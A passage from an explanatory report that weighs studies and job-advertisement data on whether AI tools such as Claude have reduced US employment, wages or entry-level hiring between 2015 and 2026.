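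In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. They found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations where Claude is used most, but slower growth in real wages. Moder and Pommer found no significant effect on wages, and the Stanford economists found little difference in base pay. Apollo's employment result covers whole occupations, so a fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds could easily go undetected.

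Elena Magrini of Lightcast told *Human Resources Director* that she saw no mass replacement of workers. She gave no figures, and her statement doesn't rule out slower hiring in particular jobs.

Lightcast's job advertisements provide firmer evidence. Iscenko and Curto Millet compared junior and senior posts in the occupations most exposed to AI, using more than 238 million advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Advertisements for both fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and the decline in junior posts levelled off sooner. If AI were mainly taking over beginners' tasks, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones.

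This may have since changed. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level roles was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, according to figures Irwin and Brown reported. In the economy as a whole, the share had barely moved.
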